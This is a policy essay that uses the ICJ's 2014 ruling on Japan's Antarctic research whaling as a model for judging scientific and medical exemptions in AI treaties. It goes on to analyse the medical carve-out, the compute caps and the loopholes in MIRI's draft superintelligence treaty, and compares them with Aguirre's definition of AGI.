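The international whaling treaty has exempted scientific research since 1946. After the treaty's members banned commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan used the exemption to keep hunting in the Antarctic, and Australia eventually took Japan to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. In 2014 the Court decided whether the whaling that Japan called scientific was really for science. It did so without defining science or establishing anyone's motives, so its method could also work for AI.

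### The exemption and the moratorium

Governments adopted the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could continue. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote. Catch limits and similar rules are in a Schedule that the IWC can amend by a three-quarters majority, but an amendment doesn't bind a government that objects in time.

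Article VIII of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) lets any member government give its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit", and whaling under the permit is exempt from the rest of the treaty. Since 1979, governments have had to submit proposed permits to the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee, which can only comment on them.

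Article VIII also requires permit holders to process the whales "so far as practicable", and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. The rule was presumably meant to avoid waste, and it mattered little while commercial whaling was legal. Once commercial whaling stopped, the rule allowed a research programme to supply a meat market.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista. IWC catch records show that Japan's Antarctic fleet killed 1,941 minke whales under the objection in 1986/87, and 273 under research permits the following season.

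Japan had made little use of research permits before the moratorium. WWF, the conservation group, counts 840 whales that Japan killed under them in the preceding 31 years, or about 27 a year. Statista's figure for 1987 to 2019 is 17,637, or about 550 a year. Iceland also used Article VIII, killing an average of 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exporting most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a campaign report. The exemption's wording did not change, but it became far more useful once commercial whaling was illegal.

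### JARPA II

Japan's first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, ran for 18 years and killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005 and was the programme the International Court of Justice judged in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The judgment lists its four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, to model competition between whale species, to track changes in the boundaries between whale stocks, and to improve the management of minke whales. The second aim drew on the idea that past hunting of large whales had left more krill for the smaller minkes, which might now have less to eat as the large species recovered.

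| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a season on average, 103 in 2012/13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons combined |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons at zero | None |

Japan spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair, and its main ship could not haul larger fin whales on board. Japan blamed the shortfall in minkes on a fire and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. Australia thought Japan was catching fewer whales because people were buying less whale meat. The Court found that no single reason explained the gap.

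Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation it subsidised and supervised. Sales of whale meat helped pay for the research.

### Japan's scientific case and Australia's charge

Japan argued that the moratorium created a need for research, since the IWC had adopted it because data on whale stocks were inadequate. Some of the data also required dead whales. Researchers estimate a whale's age from its ear plugs and study its diet from its stomach contents, and Australia accepted that nobody can examine internal organs without killing the animal. Japan's ships followed routes set in advance, even through areas with few whales, and took animals at random, whereas a commercial fleet would look for the largest. Australia did not claim that the planned catches would harm whale stocks.

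The Institute of Cetacean Research counted 101 peer-reviewed papers from JARPA and JARPA II by 2008. But 86 of these appeared before 2006, so they provide little information about JARPA II.

Australia called JARPA II a "guise" for commercial whaling. Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was to ensure whaling could continue "in some form or another". The judgment also quotes the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that minke meat was prized as sashimi and that the Antarctic programme was necessary for "a stable supply".

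A court that decided the case on motive might have ruled against Japan on this evidence alone. But Japan had a reasonable answer. It openly wanted to resume commercial whaling on a sustainable basis, and a government may do research to show that an activity is sustainable.

### The Court's test

The Court first considered who decides what counts as research. Japan had argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to evaluate the research. The Court accepted that a government may refuse a permit or set its conditions, but held that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision.

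The Court then split the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" into two requirements, both of which a programme has to meet.

The programme must involve scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria for such research, including peer review and a rule that researchers kill whales only when no other method would work. The Court rejected them because they described good science rather than what the treaty meant, and it declined to write its own definition. JARPA II collected and analysed data systematically, so the judges accepted that it could "broadly be characterized as 'scientific research'".

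The killing must also be "for purposes of" that research. To decide this, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It looked at how many whales Japan planned to kill, how Japan chose that number, whether it had considered other methods, how the actual catch compared with the plan, and what the research had produced. The Court did not ask whether the aims were important or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them.

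This test explains why selling meat did not decide the case. The treaty allows the sale, so it was not proof of abuse by itself, but Japan could not kill more whales than the research justified in order to fund it. The Court treated mixed motives similarly, since governments often have several goals for one policy. Officials could want jobs or whale meat as well as data, provided that the research aims alone justified the programme. New Zealand, which intervened in the case, had argued for a stricter reading in which research had to be the exclusive purpose, similar to the "sole purpose" that the EU's AI Act requires.

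### The facts that decided the case

JARPA II failed the second requirement mainly because Japan could not explain its catch targets. Japan had doubled the minke target from about 400 under JARPA and added two species, citing new aims of studying the ecosystem and competition between species. But the judges found that the two programmes had much the same aims and methods. Japan had also started JARPA II a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, to avoid a gap in the data. The Court thought this supported Australia's theory that Japan's real priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

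The calculations left Japan much freedom in choosing a target. One aim was to detect changes in the share of mature female minkes that were pregnant. Detecting a fall of 1.5% a year required 663 whales a year if researchers wanted a result within six years, but only 87 if they waited twelve. Japan chose six years for minkes but twelve for fin and humpback whales, although it meant to study how the three species compete. Its research plan rarely explained such choices, which consistently led to a total of about 850 minkes. Australia argued that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards, and the Court found that the lack of explanation gave this argument some support.

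The targets for the larger whales were too low. Japan calculated that its researchers needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but it planned to take 50. Lars Walløe, the scientific expert called by Japan, thought the minke target was about the right size, but he also testified that the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived" and that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly.

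A judge asked what analysis Japan had done of methods that don't kill whales. Japan pointed to a one-page summary of a disagreement in 1997 and an unpublished paper from 2007, neither of which analysed JARPA II. The 2007 paper described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. This is fairly direct evidence, from Japan's own documents, that money affected the design.

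Finally, Japan kept the same aims and targets even though it was catching half the planned minkes and no humpbacks. If the research could succeed with so few whales, the targets were probably too high. By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minkes, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. These used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's aims.

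The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. It did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial. In its view the moratorium covers all whaling except genuine research and subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, so a programme that fails the research test is banned whether or not it is commercial. The Court also found that Japan had followed the procedure for submitting its plans to the Scientific Committee, which suggests that the procedure did little to ensure that permits were for scientific research.

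### The redesigned programme and Japan's departure

The judgment ended JARPA II but not research whaling. Australia had asked for an order against any future permits that were not for research, but the Court thought this unnecessary because the treaty already prohibits them. Japan submitted a new plan, NEWREP-A, in November 2014. According to an outline from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the target was 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, with a review after six. This was about 60% below the old target, but only a quarter below the average number Japan had been killing.

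An expert panel reviewed the plan in February 2015. RNZ (2015), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that the panel did not think the plan showed a need to kill whales and asked Japan to spend two to three more years gathering information. Japan did some further analysis, and in June the government claimed in *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (Fisheries Agency of Japan and Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2015) that the committee saw "substantial progress" on several recommendations. The committee still lacked the information for a full review, but it had no power to stop the hunt, and Japan went ahead in the 2015/16 season.

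In 2016 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) passed a resolution on improving its review of research permits, according to its *Summary of Main Outcomes, Decisions and Required Actions*. In 2018 its members rejected a proposal to set catch limits for certain species, according to the IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Japan left the IWC in 2019, which the treaty allows with about six months' notice. It now hunts commercially in the western North Pacific. The Fisheries Agency of Japan calculates catch limits with the IWC's method and publishes them in *Whaling Affairs*.

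Japan left five years after the judgment and soon after the vote on catch limits, so the judgment was probably not the main cause. But the research exemption may have helped keep Japan in the treaty. While Japan could hunt under Article VIII, it had less reason to leave, and it had to report its permits and submit its plans for review.

### Applying the test to scientific AI

Article VIII's biggest weakness was that the government granting the exemption also wanted whaling to continue. A superintelligence treaty could easily have the same problem if each country licensed its own developers. The US government, for example, would be judging models from its own partners in the Genesis Mission, such as OpenAI.

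The Court's test would work better than relying on a stated purpose. Suppose the company with the drug-research assistant asked for a scientific exemption from a ban. Officials could ask why the research needed such a large and general model, and whether the company had tried narrow models or a smaller general one. After a few years they could compare the model's actual use with the plan and ask what research it had produced. They would not need to know whether the company secretly hoped to sell a general assistant. The company could charge drug companies for access and still qualify, but not if it made the model more general than the research required in order to attract other customers.

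Requiring the party that claims an exemption to explain its choices would also work well for AI. Japan lost largely because it had no record of why it chose its sample sizes. OpenAI does not disclose how much computation or biology data went into GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Under a similar test, a developer that withheld such information from officials would have a weak case.

However, whales are much easier to count than uses of a model. The Court could compare the 850 planned deaths with the number that a calculation required. A general-purpose model can design a protein for one user while it writes advertising for another, and there is no standard formula for how general a model a research project needs. Developers could count users or queries, but these measure usage rather than capability.

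A scientific developer might also pass the test honestly, because drug research may need a very general model. The Court did not judge the importance of Japan's aims. If officials likewise declined to judge the importance of an aim such as curing all disease, that aim could justify almost any level of capability. A ban would need a limit on capability that applies even to genuine research. Article VIII has no comparable limit, since it lets each government decide how many whales may be killed.

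The whaling case was also slow. Australia filed it in 2010, more than four years after JARPA II began, and the judgment took almost four more. Australia could sue only because both countries had already accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Japan killed thousands of whales in the meantime, but this did not endanger the species, and the Court could still stop the programme. If a developer used a scientific exemption to build a superintelligence, a judgment eight years later would probably be useless, so officials would have to apply the test before training began.

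## The medical carve-out in a draft superintelligence treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published the full text of a draft treaty. It limits the computation used to train new AI models and lets an international body make exceptions for "medical technology", a term the text does not define. No government has adopted the draft, but it is detailed enough to check for loopholes that a company could use to keep training a powerful general model.

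*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues offer its articles as an illustration, say they are not experts in international law, and call many of the numbers guesses. Gaps in the wording matter because later drafters may start from this text, but they are not a serious criticism of the proposal, since negotiators would rewrite much of it.

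### The limits on training

Article IV sorts training runs by size.

| Operations in the run | Rule in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The government reports the run beforehand and gives officials access to the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for post-training | Banned |

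Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both count as training. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

The caps are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the treaty's main cap. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so they set a computation limit below the level they thought dangerous with 2025 methods, leaving some room for better methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the rate may be as high as 60-fold for developers catching up with abilities that other models already have.

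The draft treaty caps post-training separately because many large models have already been trained. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download some of them. Governments could still try to stop people from substantially improving those models, even though they could not stop people from using them.

A company could therefore keep selling a general model it trained before the treaty. It could also give the model a medical name, new instructions and connectors to hospital databases, because none of these involves training. A product like Claude for Life Sciences would need no carve-out, so calling it scientific would make no legal difference.

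Scher and colleagues accepted this because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. They acknowledge that stronger models would require controls on use as well as training. The best models have improved a lot since then, so governments would have to reconsider that judgement before adopting the text.

### Who can grant a carve-out

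The fourth paragraph of Article IV lets officials authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the treaty's technical body considers safe. A carve-out can permit supervised runs above 10²⁴ operations, with no upper limit. It can also create a presumption that officials will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

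Another version of the treaty is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In that version, Article IV has the same caps but a different procedure, and Article VIII has stricter limits on research.

| | Book's website | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a carve-out | Needs a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council | The technical body decides, but any council member can veto |
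| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Go ahead if officials do not respond within 30 days, though officials can extend the deadline | Need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Research on medical applications | No specific exemption | Allowed if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The paper's council initially consists of only the United States and China, so either country can block a carve-out. On a larger council with a two-thirds rule, other members could outvote a single objector. But the website's rule requires governments to vote for a carve-out, whereas the paper's lets one pass if nobody objects. The paper's rule is therefore stricter when one of the two countries opposes an application, and more lenient when neither examines it closely.

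Scher and colleagues presented a revised paper at a conference in 2026. It keeps the same thresholds and refers readers to the longer paper for the treaty articles, so the wording of the carve-out has not changed. MIRI's list of publications up to September 2026 includes no new treaty text.

### Why the authors allow beneficial uses

Scher and colleagues want to stop general models from becoming more capable while keeping the benefits of safe ones. They concede that the agreement would still mean giving up some beneficial AI. Exemptions reduce that loss and probably make the treaty more appealing to voters who hope for new medicines.

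Permitted uses also give countries a reason to join. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and they would have to accept monitoring. The draft follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits and inspections. Allowing peaceful uses carries a risk, however, because a peaceful nuclear programme can provide materials and expertise for a military one. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention Iran's undeclared enrichment activities and the intelligence from other governments that helped inspectors investigate them.

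### Narrow biology models and the cap

Some narrow medical and biological models need the carve-out because they exceed the cap, as published details of three well-known models show.

AlphaFold 2 would need neither approval nor a report under the draft treaty. Google DeepMind trained it on 128 cores of its TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, but in practice chips run well below full speed.

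EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 generates and analyses proteins. The company said training the largest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% above the cap.

The Arc Institute's Evo 2 models DNA. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb gives the computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. If each DNA letter counts as a token, training Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the cap. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion letters, took about 10²³ operations and would need the inspectors' approval.

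| Model | Approximate operations | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Below 7.5 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out |

The best argument for a carve-out is that without one, scientists could keep using these models after the treaty took effect, but nobody could train a successor on the scale of the largest ones. To get under the cap, EvolutionaryScale would only have to train ESM3 slightly less, but Arc would have to cut Evo 2's training by more than half.

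The examples also show that training computation is only a rough measure of how general a model is. Evo 2 exceeds the cap even though it cannot write ordinary text, and a general language model trained with 9 × 10²³ operations falls below it.

"Medical technology" describes ESM3 and Evo 2 poorly, since biologists also use such models for basic research, farming and industrial enzymes. Their developers might have to rely on the clause covering other safe activities, and a model that writes DNA raises safety questions. To reduce the risk of misuse, Arc left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. A general chatbot for hospitals could fit the word "medical" more easily than a narrow DNA model would.

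### Medical training below the cap

A company that already has a general model could give it a lot of medical training without a carve-out. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, each token of training text costs 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so the company would reach the treaty's limits after:

- 10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 billion tokens, when it needs approval;
- 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 167 billion tokens, when it reaches the post-training cap.

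If a research paper averages 10,000 tokens, the company could train on about 1.7 million papers without telling anyone and ten times as many with the inspectors' permission. For comparison, researchers made the medical model Meditron-70B in 2023 by training the general model Llama 2 on about 48 billion tokens. This took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the post-training cap.

These limits depend on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the cap after 17 billion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they could process more tokens before reaching the cap.

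Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, takes more computation per token because the model also has to write its attempts. This adds about two operations per parameter for each token, bringing the total to eight. If officials counted the writing, the 100-billion-parameter model could practise on about 125 billion tokens before reaching the cap.

The model would still be general after medical training on this scale. Under the draft, a company could plausibly turn a pre-treaty general model into a product like GPT-Rosalind without mentioning medicine to the technical body.

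The company might also split its training into smaller runs. The caps apply to each run, and Article II does not define when several runs count as one. The company could train a model on 16 billion tokens, then start a new run from that model. Ten such runs would total 160 billion tokens, yet each would be small enough to need no report. Each run would take about a week at full speed, and longer in practice, on a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest the draft leaves outside monitored facilities.

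Scher and colleagues describe their limit as a cap on total training computation, so they would presumably treat this as evasion. The treaty text should make that explicit, as California's law does by counting later fine-tuning towards its threshold.

### The limits on research

Article VIII could still restrict the company's work, whatever the size of its training runs. The paper's version covers methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required. Officials would classify such research as either banned or "controlled", meaning monitored.

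A company that trains an existing model on medical papers with familiar methods is not improving any method, so Article VIII probably would not apply. It might apply if a company invents a way to make its model plan and run months of laboratory work, because the same method could make a general agent better at almost any long project.

The paper permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This is better drafted than the carve-out in Article IV because a medical purpose alone is not enough.

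The website's version is broader, restricting any improvement in methods for creating frontier models that would increase capabilities or efficiency. *Article II* on the website defines those methods to include choosing training data and post-training, but not prompting. Under this wording, a better way of selecting medical papers for a frontier model could count as restricted research. If the website's text is the earlier one, as seems likely, the authors made more room for medical research before any company had asked them to. They wanted to limit the damage to other fields, which was a reasonable motive.

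The line between medical and general research would still be hard to draw. The treaty's research division would interpret that line and could propose changes to it, including at the request of researchers and companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft to study how inspectors could check compliance, but leaves open which research a government should restrict.

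### A drug-discovery agent applies for a carve-out

Suppose the company with the drug-research assistant from the EU example wants to train a new version after the treaty takes effect. It plans to train the model on a broad range of material using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the cap. The finished agent will search the literature, write analysis software and run research projects for days at a time. The company cannot legally train it without a carve-out.

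Several parts of the text help the company:

- **"Medical technology" has no definition.** Drug discovery is an early step in making medicines, and the company can point out that Article VIII names it among the applications the treaty encourages.
- **The carve-out covers "activities".** The company can describe what its customers do and say little about what else the model can do.
- **The list is open-ended.** If drug discovery is not medical technology, it might be another activity that officials consider safe.
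- **The text does not require a narrow model.** The company need not show that a smaller or more specialised one would fail, which is close to what the International Court of Justice asked of Japan's whaling programme.

The phrase "deemed safe by the Director-General" comes at the end of the paper's list, after "other activities". The company could also argue, then, that only those other activities need a finding of safety, and that medical technology already counts as safe under the treaty. Officials would reply that the phrase applies to the whole list, a reading that fits the treaty's aim much better.

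The carve-out was clearly not meant to exempt a general agent. The 2026 conference paper describes the aim as allowing "safe and beneficial narrow AI models", and MIRI's *Summary* says the carve-out is for "narrow safety or medical purposes". But the word "narrow" is not in the carve-out itself, and adding it before "purposes" would not solve the problem, because a very general model can serve a narrow purpose.

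The draft treaty nevertheless has considerable safeguards. The technical body "may" authorise a carve-out, so no company is entitled to one. A company has to persuade officials before it starts, and would probably need its own government's support. The United States or China could then veto the decision. Under the EU's research exemption, by contrast, a developer can decide for itself that it qualifies and wait to see whether the authorities disagree.

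Supervision would continue during training, when officials could ask for copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if they saw worrying capabilities. Versions of the paper differ on which runs need inspectors' approval and must use pre-approved training techniques. One version applies both rules only to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which leaves out the very large runs that a carve-out might permit. Another applies them to every run above 10²² operations.

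A carve-out from Article IV would not make superintelligence legal. Article I bans it, and Article II defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The ban is an important backstop against a "medical superintelligence", but it is hard to apply before training. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would not apply to a company with a carve-out, because the company would have authorisation.

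The application would probably fail in the treaty's first years, because officials who had just signed the treaty would know it was meant to prevent a general agent at thirty times the cap. The danger comes later, when drug companies can point to treatments that patients are waiting for. Each power might also tolerate the other's medical project in return for approval of its own.

Governments outside the Executive Council could not block a carve-out. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement would resist short-term pressure because the council must agree unanimously to amend it. But that rule does not cover carve-outs, which take effect unless a council member objects and have no expiry date in the draft. The carve-out provision is still harder to abuse than the whaling treaty's research exemption, which let each government issue permits to its own whalers.

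### Aguirre's definition by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes a different approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" rather than the usual "artificial general intelligence". Autonomy is how far a system can pursue goals without human direction, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems high in all three and favours building tools that lack at least one.

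Medicine plays no part in this definition, so it sorts some products differently from the draft treaty.

| Product | Draft treaty | Aguirre's three properties |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Free | High in intelligence within its field, low in the others |
| A successor to Evo 2 of the same size | Banned without a carve-out | Low in generality and autonomy |
| A general model from before the treaty, with medical connectors | Legal to use | High in generality and intelligence; autonomy depends on its tools and permissions |
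| The new drug-discovery agent | Banned without a carve-out | High in all three |

The treaty's cap applies equally to the successor to Evo 2 and the drug-discovery agent, so officials would have to distinguish them when considering carve-outs. Aguirre's definition already distinguishes them. It also handles category drift better, because the hypothetical oncology assistant would go from rating high on two of its properties to rating high on three as it turned into a research agent, even though every new function was medical.

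A company could still try to keep its product out of the most dangerous class. It might require a scientist to approve each step the agent proposes, but this would do little to reduce the agent's autonomy if the scientist approved every proposal without reading it. It might also instruct the agent to discuss only medicine, which would make the product look less general without changing the model. As with Microsoft's MAI-DxO, officials would have to decide whether to test the product or the model. They would also have to decide what level of each property counts as high, and there is no agreed scale.

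Aguirre combines the definition with limits of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model, partly because computation is easier to measure. The training limit is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's. The drug-discovery agent would be well below it, so the limit would not prohibit the agent, though Aguirre would regulate it strictly and make its developers liable for harm. His definition is harder to satisfy with a label, but his limits would let the company train a much larger model.

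Negotiators could combine the stricter part of each proposal by keeping the cap at 10²⁴ operations and granting medical carve-outs only to models that are low in generality, whatever their customers use them for. A successor to Evo 2 could then qualify, but the drug-discovery agent could not.
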